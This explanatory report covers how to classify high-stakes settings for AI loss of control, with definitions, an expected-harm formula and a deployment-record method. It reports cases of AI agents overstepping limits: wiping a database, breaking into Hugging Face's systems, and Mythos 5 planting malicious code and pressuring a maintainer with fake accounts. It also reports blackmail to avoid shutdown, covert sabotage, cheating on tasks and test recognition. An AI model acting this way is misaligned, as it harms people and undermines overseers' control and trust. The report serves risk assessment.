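# Classifying High-Stakes Settings for AI Loss of Control

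## What loss of control means and why the setting matters

Loss of control, in AI safety, means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and that serious harm follows or may follow. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Lawmakers took it up only recently. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify and report incidents that include loss of control. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task) undertake to assess and reduce risks that include loss of control.

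The harm from a loss of control depends partly on the AI system and partly on where people use it. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. An AI system's *setting* combines the environment it works in, such as a hospital or a power company, with its use case, the task it performs there. The practical reason to classify settings is that policymakers can examine a system's setting even when they cannot determine its dangers by inspecting the system itself.

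### Two definitions and a wiped database

Under the Code of Practice, loss of control is the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, used a stricter definition, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their testers. They chose these two definitions from many because both came out of long consultation with many parties, but the two cover different events.

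In one real incident, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) deleted an entire production database, the live records a service depends on, after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct the system, so this was a loss of control on a literal reading of the Code, but not under the Safety Report's definition, because taking back control was simple.

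Stix and colleagues advise against reading the Code so literally. None of the concrete loss-of-control scenarios they found in the literature described anything as small as a lost database. The Code also lists loss of control as a *systemic risk*, a category for risks that have a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale from a model to the businesses that build on it. The argument from the Code's text is much stronger than the one from the literature, which mostly reflects what people who write about catastrophes choose to write about. The European Commission describes the chapter that contains the definition as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, so it places no duties on a hospital that uses such a model.

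In the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible", though their glossary keeps the older phrase, "no clear path". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older phrase leaves it open whether an AI system counts as out of control when people can stop it, but only at ruinous expense. Under the newer wording, it does. The database case falls outside both definitions, and Bengio and colleagues treat failures of that size separately, as reliability problems.

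Other definitions of loss of control differ in what they include. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, describes it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This definition includes harm but does not specify whether people can recover. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) more briefly describes people no longer having control over an AI system "and its impacts". Including impacts is useful because switching a system off does not always stop what it has set going. Writers also disagree about how capable an AI system must be. Some think only an AI more intelligent than humans could cause a loss of control, while others require only that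 it be sufficiently capable.

All of these definitions concern what Bengio and colleagues call *active* loss of control. They exclude the *passive* kind, in which societies come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens without any one system escaping it. Classifying individual settings helps much less with passive loss of control, because it builds up across all of them.

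### Deviation, Bounded and Strict

Stix and colleagues studied how people describe loss of control instead of picking a definition. They reviewed 130 works from academics, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and the researchers placed these on two scales. *Severity* is how many people a failure harms, and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt the harm it has already started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which does not include standing the fallen ones back up.

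They distinguished three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but that people can easily contain. Examples are the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected machines offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, with human extinction as the standard example.

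Eight of the 12 scenarios were classified as Bounded and four as Strict. All 12 are imagined, so the count is evidence of what researchers worry about, but only weak evidence of how often each degree will occur. Stix and colleagues also warn that none of their boundaries is exact. They separate Deviation from Bounded by a sum of money taken from a US government assessment of national threats.

Although they call Deviation a "degree" of loss of control, they do not count it as loss of control, and the rest of their analysis covers only Bounded and Strict events. This keeps attention on the failures that matter most but, as they acknowledge, leaves out small failures that may be early warnings of large ones. Control can also be lost gradually, so a Bounded event may already be developing before there is any damage to measure.

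### Inside the system and outside it

How large a failure is depends partly on the AI system itself. Its *capabilities* are what it can do under ideal conditions, such as copying its own software to a new server. Its *propensities* are what it tends to do in real use, such as concealing its mistakes from the people supervising it.

The rest lies outside the system, in the choices people make when they deploy it. They choose the setting, such as gathering and processing information at an intelligence agency. They also choose the system's *affordances*, the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as internet access. Finally, they set its *permissions*, the kinds of action it is authorised to take through those affordances, such as publishing posts on a social media site.

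Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. An AI system may be able to access and read a social media site without being authorised to post on it, and authorisation to post is useless if the system cannot access the site. Permissions also affect how much people see of what a system does, because a system with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. A great deal also depends on whether permissions are enforced. In the database case, the user had withheld permission in words, but the agent's access still let it delete the records.

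Stix and colleagues build their framework, DAP, on the outside factors: deployment context (their name for the setting), affordances and permissions. They grant that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be more intuitive, and even ideal, but object that researchers do not agree on what it should include.

Lists of the capabilities relevant to loss of control differ. The 2025 Safety Report included persuasion and offensive hacking, while the Code's list includes behaviours such as power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. Researchers also disagree about what a single capability consists of. For instance, they still dispute whether an AI system that can keep itself going without human help must also be able to copy itself before it poses a risk. No one knows the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. AI companies have set thresholds for AI that does AI research,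 but they measure different things. Anthropic's first threshold in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's was AI progress running substantially faster than its historical rate. Such thresholds usually cover one capability at a time, so they miss cases where two moderate capabilities are dangerous together.

Somani and colleagues had reported the same lack of consensus a few months earlier, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found experts divided over which capabilities a loss of control would require, and at what level. Measurement has since become harder. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reported that behaviour which undermines human control had become a major challenge to safety testing in practice, as well as an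 early warning of loss of control. One such behaviour is recognising tests. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its results may be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use, and factors that people can check without the model's cooperation become more valuable.

Capabilities still matter. Internet access is dangerous only to the extent that a system can exploit it, and according to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an environment that gives the system the opportunity. Stix and colleagues also expect their levers to weaken with time, because commercial and strategic pressure will push organisations to grant more access, and a sufficiently advanced system might persuade people to grant it or find a way round the limits. The reason to start outside the system is practical, since an operator can cut an internet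 connection today without a theory of which capabilities matter.

Bengio and colleagues name three similar outside factors. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems and processes that the AI system interacts with, such as an energy grid. *Access* corresponds to affordances, and *permissions* are the same in both works. They call the setting the "deployment environment", which can be confusing because Stix and colleagues define the setting as the environment plus the use case. Bengio and colleagues cite the *Playbook* for their three factors, and Charlotte Stix, its first author, belongs to their writing group, so the similarity between the two lists is not independent support for either.

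### Misalignment and plain faults

Access and permissions do no damage while a system works properly. Stix and colleagues identify the trigger as a *malfunction*, in which the AI system does not behave as intended. They distinguish two kinds, misalignment and plain technical faults.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach the location rather than the coin, and nothing in its training had exposed the difference. Misalignment can also come from a target that only approximates what people want. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators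 that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

Stix and colleagues call a fault that involves no wrong aim a "pure malfunction". Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. When users asked what a certain odd string of characters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute". The string was so rare that the models had never used it.

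The facts alone do not show whether the database was wiped because of misalignment or a plain fault. The difference hardly matters for judging a setting, since the records are gone in both cases. It matters more in the long run, because plain faults would remain even if researchers solved misalignment completely, and people often do not learn that a particular fault is possible until it occurs.

Stix and colleagues go further and hold that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. I would not rely heavily on that claim, because Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that someone might deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be freer. Such a system would be doing what its user intended. Stix and colleagues treat misuse as one way a malfunction can arise, which works only if a malfunction is defined by the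 developer's intentions rather than the user's.

### The two marks of a high-stakes setting

Stix and colleagues distinguish high-stakes settings by what happens after a malfunction, which is not necessarily more likely there than elsewhere. They propose that these settings share two characteristics. First, malfunctions there can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Second, features such as high complexity and little time to respond make a malfunction more likely to escalate into a rapid and unavoidable *cascading failure*, in which the failure of one system causes failures in others connected to it. They cite Charles Perrow, a sociologist who published a study of accidents in complex technologies in 1984, for the idea of escalation.

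Their first candidates are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. Infrastructure and the military recur in the concrete scenarios they collected. They add AI research because AI companies and outside researchers increasingly treat it as a source of risk. They propose the two marks without testing them on a range of real settings, and they don't say how to classify a setting that has only one.

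## How the setting changes the expected harm

The two marks that Stix and colleagues propose, severe harm and likely escalation, both appear as terms in a short formula for *expected harm*, which is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For one AI system in one setting:

*expected yearly harm = tasks × malfunction probability × [(1 − escalation probability) × routine loss + escalation probability × severe loss]*

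"Tasks" is the number of tasks the system performs in a year. Multiplying it by the malfunction probability, the chance that any one task goes wrong, gives the expected number of malfunctions per year. The square brackets contain the average loss from one malfunction. Most malfunctions stay small and cause only the routine loss, such as the hours someone spends restoring a file. The *escalation probability* is the chance that a given malfunction grows into a severe event, which causes the severe loss instead.

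Most of these terms clearly depend on the setting. Operators decide how many tasks to hand over. Both losses depend on what the system can damage and who relies on it. The escalation probability depends on how tightly the parts of the setting are connected and how much time people have to step in. It is less obvious whether the malfunction probability also depends on the setting.

The formula is crude. It allows only two sizes of loss, though real losses come in every size, and it measures them in money, which works much better for lost revenue than for lost lives. But it is good enough to show how much the expected harm can differ between two settings.

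### Ten malfunctions a year in two settings

The numbers below are illustrative. The same model does a million tasks a year in each setting and malfunctions equally often.

| | Ordinary setting | High-stakes setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malfunction probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Escalation probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Routine loss | $2,000 | $20,000 |
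| Severe loss | $1 million | $1.4 billion |
| Expected yearly harm | $29,980 | about $140.2 million |

Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. This is the $1 billion threshold at which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event in 2011, adjusted for inflation.

In both settings the model malfunctions ten times a year. In the ordinary setting, an average malfunction costs 0.999 × $2,000 + 0.001 × $1 million, or $2,998, so ten cost $29,980. In the high-stakes setting, the average is 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $1.4 billion, or about $14 million, so ten cost about $140.2 million, almost 4,700 times as much.

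The rare, severe event accounts for a third of the expected harm in the ordinary setting and over 99% in the high-stakes setting, where routine failures contribute only $198,000. This makes an operator's experience a poor guide to the expected harm in the high-stakes setting. The severe event happens there once in ten years on average, so an operator has about a 60% chance of seeing none in five years. If the event were ten times rarer, that chance would be about 95%, so five years without one is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

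Testing has the same limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers forecast a new model's misbehaviour by having it write the next reply in real conversations with an older model. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The severe event in the example is equally rare, at one in 10 million tasks, so a test of 1 million tasks would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

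### Whether the malfunction rate depends on the setting

The example gives both settings the same malfunction probability. Stix and colleagues claim only that malfunctions are not *necessarily* more likely in high-stakes settings. Malfunction rates could differ greatly between settings without contradicting this claim, as long as they did not reliably rise with the stakes.

How often AI models took forbidden actions in simulated work varied with the kind of work. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five models through simulated office and engineering work. Every task was legitimate and could be finished in a permitted way. In the riskiest condition, the models worked under pressure, a summary of their earlier work omitted the rules on what they must not do, and a forbidden action was available. Across ten kinds of work, the models took the forbidden action in 62%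 of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 20% for setting up access rights to 100% for preparing to reverse a software update.

These rates are not obviously related to the stakes. Models permanently deleted records without authorisation in 28% of runs and paid customer refunds in 48%, although a company can recover more easily from a wrong refund. With only 25 runs for each kind of work, chance could explain the gap between those two figures, but not the gap between 20% and 100%. The researchers designed the test condition to produce failures, so the high overall rate is not an estimate of how often agents fail in real work.

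Whether a task is possible seems to matter more than what is at stake. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incidents in which agents exceeded their limits or tried to. In the largest, in May 2026, OpenAI agents being tested built an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. By Bouke's calculation, a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents have more to discuss when they are stuck, and the ratio measures unauthorised communication rather than damage. Still, it suggests that a use case full of impossible requests will produce more malfunctions than an easy one, whatever the stakes.

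The software around a model also changes how it behaves. Some OpenAI models use a web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search, which is known as *calculator hacking*. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They also found misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions over the same period.

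*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes the general argument with a thought experiment. Two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other adds software that makes the model first ask about the patient's medications and allergies. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference in behavior. A policymaker who wants to estimate the probability of a malfunction at a hospital therefore needs to test the system as the hospital runs it.

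#### Models that suspect a test

Even a test of the whole system can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to sort tests from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

High-stakes work makes this problem worse. Companies still rarely deploy models in such work, so a model that receives a high-stakes task has some reason to suspect a test, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out. The main example in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) is an Anthropic model. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model considered whether it was being tested, most often in scenarios close to loss of control,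 such as those about resisting shutdown. In the experiments in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), even models that were told they were in real use put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%.

The case study is somewhat reassuring. If the tasks are the same in tests and in real use, the model should be equally likely to suspect a test in both, so the test remains a fair guide to how it behaves in real use. That may not last, because the suspicion could fade as high-stakes deployments become common.

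It is also unclear whether suspecting a simulation makes a model behave better or worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode safely, adding to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. The model attacked in every such replay, even though when asked separately it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

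Suspecting an *alignment* test, by contrast, generally made a model hold back. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. The later Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say whether these models were better aligned or only better at recognising the test. A high-stakes setting might therefore make a model more careful if it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, or less careful if it concludes that nobody real can get hurt.

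Misaligned behaviour occurs in high-stakes simulations. In 2025, researchers reported that models in experimental scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues added cases of AI agents secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud. These cases show that such failures are possible, but without matching ordinary tasks for comparison, they cannot show that high stakes make failure more likely.

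#### Attackers and stricter checks

Attackers also have more reason to target high-stakes systems, such as a power company's, than low-stakes ones, such as a recipe website's. By hiding instructions in the documents a model reads, they can cause malfunctions that would never have happened by accident. This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, but that evidence is about AI as a weapon, and we can infer little from it about how often anyone attacks the AI systems inside a hospital or a power grid.

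However, high-stakes settings often have stricter checks, and checks can work very well. When Ying and colleagues restored the missing rules and changed nothing else, violations fell from 62% to zero in 250 runs, though the true rate could still be about 1.5%. In an earlier part of the study, models with the rules in full view took an available forbidden action in 9.33% of runs. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible programming tasks on which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could flag a task for human review.

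The malfunction probability should account for a check only if the check prevents malfunctions. A check that catches a malfunction afterwards lowers the escalation probability instead, and should be counted only there.

None of these studies properly tests the premise, which would require comparing the same model on the same kind of task in a high-stakes setting and an ordinary one. Their results are consistent with the premise as Stix and colleagues word it, because rates vary widely but don't clearly rise with the stakes. The example simplifies this by treating the rates as equal, which is fairly safe when the consequences differ so much. The malfunction probability in the high-stakes setting would have to be almost 4,700 times lower, at about 1 in 470 million, for the example's two settings to have the same expected harm. The measured differences are much smaller: fivefold between kinds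 of work, 21-fold between forecast and real use, and 47-fold between never-solved and solved tasks. However, when two settings have severe losses within a factor of ten of each other, the malfunction rate could easily determine which is worse.

### Where capability comes in

The setting matters little if a system lacks the capability to do harm, even if that setting is a missile base. The formula accounts for this because its terms are multiplied, so a malfunction probability near zero brings the total close to zero. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's breakdown of its own misalignment risk also relies on the limited capability of current models. Stix and colleagues accept that capability limits what a system can do, but add that affordances determine how close it can get to that limit. For example, a model that can write persuasive emails cannot send them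 without an email account.

The objection is weaker for plain faults, because a mediocre system in a high-stakes setting can do great damage by accident. The coding agent that wiped a production database needed delete access but no remarkable ability.

A model's capability affects several parts of the formula, sometimes in unexpected directions. Better models make fewer ordinary mistakes, which lowers the malfunction probability, but they also get past obstacles that would have stopped a weaker model. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the 100 scenarios, the main reason in its recorded reasoning was a practical barrier, such as failing to create an account, rather than the harm the attack would do. The same was true of Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, which attempted delivery in 8% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. Some of the safety of models like these therefore comes from their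 inability to carry out an attack, and it will disappear as models become more capable.

More capable agents also work for longer, which gives them more chances to go wrong within one task. Bouke models a task as a series of attempts, each of which may finish the job, stop safely, overstep the limits or lead to another attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of overstepping and a 1% chance of finishing the job, the chance of overstepping rises from 1% for one attempt to about 9% for up to ten. The probability of a malfunction during a task therefore depends partly on how long the operator lets the agent keep trying.

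The escalation probability can also rise, because people cannot stop a failure they have not noticed. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute placed Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the model continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors, usually covertly.

A system's capability also affects where people use it. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili call the analogy faulty because climbers choose their mountain, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane whose engine is the AI. Their objection is fair about who consents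 to the risk, but it doesn't change how the expected harm is calculated. Suppose a better model malfunctions half as often in the example's high-stakes setting, but its operator gives it three times as many tasks, and its failures are harder to spot and escalate twice as often. The expected harm then triples, to about $420 million a year.

A capable system may not stay in the setting it was classified in, which is a harder problem for any classification of settings. Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment, and the rest occurred in tests and training. In 19 of the 22, an environment that was meant to be isolated had an open route to the internet. In 20, the environment let the agent's unauthorised action take effect, though this is weak evidence of how often environments fail, because blocked attempts are seldom reported as incidents. But the Hugging Face break-in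 began in a test and ended in another company's live systems, so an assessment that counted only the losses possible inside the test environment would have missed the largest loss.

### Copies that fail together

The formula describes one deployment, but many organisations may run copies of the same model. Suppose 100 of them each use it in a setting like the high-stakes one above, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a severe event in any year. On average, they will have ten severe events a year, costing $14 billion.

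If the organisations fail independently, the number of severe events stays fairly close to ten a year and would exceed 20 less than once in 500 years. If a single fault affects every copy at once, nine years in ten pass without a severe event and the tenth has 100 of them, costing $140 billion. The average cost is $14 billion a year in both cases, because it is the sum of each organisation's expected loss, which is the same whether or not the failures coincide. But a government or an insurer has to get through the worst year, which is much more expensive when they do.

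Copies of a model have the same training and so tend to have the same weaknesses. Bouke warns against assuming that agents are independent just because they cannot communicate, since a common model, a shared environment or an equally difficult task can make them fail together. Real cases probably lie between full independence and a single shared fault, because organisations use the same model with different software and checks.

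When agents can communicate, they may also spread a failure among themselves. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents coordinated through a channel nobody had intended for that use. Such incidents cannot show how much of the joint failure came from shared weaknesses and how much from messages between agents.

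Shared faults also make clean records less informative. If the one-in-ten estimate were right and the 100 organisations failed independently, the chance of a year without a severe event at any of them would be less than 1 in 30,000. Such a year would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. If one fault affected them all, the chance would be 90%, and 100 clean records would provide no more evidence than one.

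The average stays the same only if the total loss is the sum of what each organisation would lose on its own. If 100 organisations need the same engineers and spare parts in the same week, each recovers more slowly and loses more. People also have less chance of stopping the next failure before it escalates, so the average rises too.

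## Describing the setting before classifying it

To estimate the terms of the expected-harm formula, an assessor needs to know what the AI system does and what surrounds it. The assessor therefore starts by describing the use case and the environment separately, and then judges them together.

Stix and colleagues compare two military deployments. In one, an AI system only scans archive documents and converts them from one script to another. In the other, an AI system is part of a targeting system in active use. Both are in the same environment, but only the targeting system is a high-stakes setting. A policymaker who classified by sector would put both in the same class, and would either burden the archive with unnecessary safeguards or leave the targeting system with too few.

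Classifying a setting by its use case alone can be just as misleading. Stix and colleagues also give the example of an assistant that reads and answers someone's email. If the inbox mostly receives newsletters and invitations, a malfunction is an annoyance. If a leaked message could endanger someone's life, the setting is higher-stakes, even though the assistant does the same job.

The archive example depends on the system doing nothing else. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) imagine an assistant at a US intelligence agency that handles similar material, 11 scanned pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary, and if the assistant treats the unmarked lines as unclassified, it may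 reveal top-secret information. The description "processes scanned documents" would fit both this assistant and the archive system, but the assistant can also open files at every classification level and write summaries for people who aren't cleared to see all of them.

### What the record contains

Six questions are enough to tell these cases apart:

1. What task does the AI system perform?
2. Which systems can it read, and which can it change?
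3. Who acts on its output, and do they check it first?
4. What else do the systems it can read or change connect to?
5. How many copies run?
6. Who can stop it?

The answers should describe one specific deployment rather than a product in general. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a longer record of this kind for AI agents in banks. It also covers the model version, the surrounding software and the accountable owner. They note that an agent with read-only access in an isolated test poses a different risk from the same agent with working credentials for live systems. Their proposal is still a working draft, but this point needs little testing.

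The second question is easy to answer wrongly, because written policy and actual access often differ. A policy may allow an agent only to read a database while its login also lets it write, much as with the wiped production database. Hsu and colleagues would note the conflict in the record and mark whether each entry came from a test, the live settings, what someone said, or another source. It also matters whether people can undo a change. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by reversibility, which separates a draft that a person can discard from a completed wire transfer that nobody can recall.

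*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports list the databases, payment systems and other services that each of an agent's tools can reach. To answer the fourth question, an assessor can start by making the same list before anything goes wrong, then ask what each service can affect.

The count of copies should include those that other organisations run, as far as the assessor can find out. Hsu and colleagues warn that separate records for each agent would not reveal a fault that all the agents share.

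The answer to the last question should name a person or a role. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied what AI companies publish about their controls on AI agents that write code inside the company. They found no named holder of the authority to pause or restrict an agent. One named role could temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but none could narrow one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have such people and not say so publicly. An assessor inside the organisation isn't limited to published material, so gaps in it don't justify leaving the entry blank.

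### Agents without a fixed use case

The first question may have no single answer for a general-purpose agent. The assessor can record the agent's *intended* use (what the provider or operator has in mind), its *foreseeable* use (what people are likely to use it for), or its *actual* use (what is recorded in its logs).

Intended use is known before deployment, and a regulator can hold the provider to it. But providers have a reason to describe their products as harmless. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this problem for the EU's AI Act. They start from the provider's intended purpose, but if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended too. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose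 marketing promotes it. An operator who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose may take on the provider's legal obligations. If the logs show that people regularly give the agent other work, intended use was the wrong basis for describing the setting.

Recording foreseeable use lets an assessor catch a dangerous use before it happens. But people can foreseeably ask an agent with a computer and an internet connection to do almost anything, so counting all of these uses would make nearly every setting look high-stakes and the classification useless. The assessor has included too many uses if the ones that raised the class require access the agent does not have. The absence of those uses from the logs is much weaker evidence that they should be excluded, since a rare use may take years to appear.

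A record of actual use is the most accurate description of a setting, but it is available only after deployment. Use may change from month to month, and the record is inaccurate if the mix of tasks has shifted since the last review.

A reasonable compromise is to start with a list of every foreseeable use that the agent's access permits, and to add any others found in the logs. The assessor should take a use off the list only when the operator has removed the access it requires. This will overstate the risk of some agents, but the operator can correct that by cutting access, which is worth doing anyway.

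### Advice that people follow

An AI system that only gives advice can be safer than one that acts, because a person can reject a bad recommendation, but how much safer depends on how often people do. Suppose an assistant makes 100 wrong recommendations a year. Ten take effect if the person receiving them rejects 90, but 90 take effect if that person rejects only ten, almost as many as if the assistant had acted alone.

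Hsu and colleagues cite automation research finding that people who supervise a competent machine become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex. In their scheme, if the logs show reflexive approval, a deployment cannot count as one where a person approves every important action, even if the software requires a click.

European regulators classify systems differently. *Critical Infrastructure*, an official EU guide from the AI Act Service Desk, gives the example of a tool that warns grid operators of a coming outage, which it classifies as not high-risk. Its reasons include that the operator decides what to do and that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning doesn't cover outages the tool fails to predict, which could matter a great deal if operators had stopped looking for trouble themselves. Another of the guide's examples, a live translation tool for public transport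 staff, is high-risk even though it only relays messages.

Two other examples are hard to tell apart. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. The same product could fit both descriptions, so an assessor would have to watch how operators use it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect the class under the Commission's draft, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose. This prevents a company from lowering the class with a token check, but it also means that effective human review does not lower it.

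The drawback of treating advice as action is that it covers a great deal of ordinary software. The best way to decide is to measure how well reviewers catch bad advice. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting wrong recommendations, intercepting any that a reviewer approves, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If most get through, the assessor was wrong to treat the advice as harmless. If reviewers catch nearly all of them, treating it as action was too strict. Approvals that take two seconds are a warning sign, but a high approval rate proves little by itself, because the advice may be good.

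### Where the setting ends

A record can cover a single tool, a whole ministry or anything in between. A narrow record is short, has one clear owner and is easy to check against the live settings. US federal computer security takes roughly this narrow approach. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's boundary to exclude any connected system that has its own authorisation.

When the parts of a system are assessed separately, each can pass without anyone examining the combination. Hsu and colleagues describe three agents that could not complete a transaction alone: one retrieves data, another prepares the transaction and a third submits it. One remedy is to keep the boundary narrow but mark every connection leading out of it, as FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, requires in its boundary diagrams. Another is to assess connected parts together. The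 law firm Gowling WLG reads the Commission's draft as taking this approach, which would prevent a provider from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a system into modules. PLMJ, another law firm, notes that the draft treats genuinely separable functions differently.

A ministry needs only one broad record, which covers these combinations and the faults that many tools share. But that record puts the archive and the targeting system back in the same class. Banks have met a similar problem with platforms on which staff build their own agents, as 20,000 employees do on one platform at BNY. Hsu and colleagues consider a single record for such a platform too broad to be useful. They would give the platform a record that sets an upper limit on what any agent can do, and give each agent its own record that refers to the platform's record. The same arrangement would suit a ministry.

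A boundary was too narrow if a failure causes losses in a system missing from the record, as happens when a test environment turns out to have internet access. If the answers to most of the six questions depend on which tool is meant, the boundary was too broad.

Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same sources to draw different boundaries. They drew theirs around the AI company, but conceded that this appears to understate the stakes because society bears the worst losses. Assessors should therefore record their reason for choosing a boundary, so that others can challenge it.

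### A water company's assistant

Suppose a city water company uses an AI assistant to answer residents' questions. To find burst pipes faster, the company later proposes letting the assistant pass residents' complaints of low pressure straight to the system that controls the pumps. The table gives the record before and after that change. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Current assistant | With the added connection |
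|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers questions about bills, repairs and water quality | Also reports suspected burst pipes |
| Systems it can read and change | Reads help pages, official notices and the resident's own account; opens repair tickets | Also sends alerts to the pump controls |
| Who acts on its output | Residents, usually without checking; a dispatcher, who reads each ticket before sending a crew | Also the pump controls, which lower the pressure automatically |
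| Connections | The ticket system leads only to the dispatcher's screen | The pump controls affect the supply to the whole city |
| Copies | Up to 200 conversations at once on one model; 30 other water companies use the same product | No change |
| Who can stop it | The customer service manager on duty, within five minutes | The manager can stop the assistant, but only the control room can restore the pressure |

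According to the current record, residents act on the assistant's answers about water quality, and no dispatcher checks those answers first. The assistant could therefore harm residents even though it has no access to the pumps. If it told them that their tap water was safe while an official boil-water notice was in effect, some would drink it unboiled.

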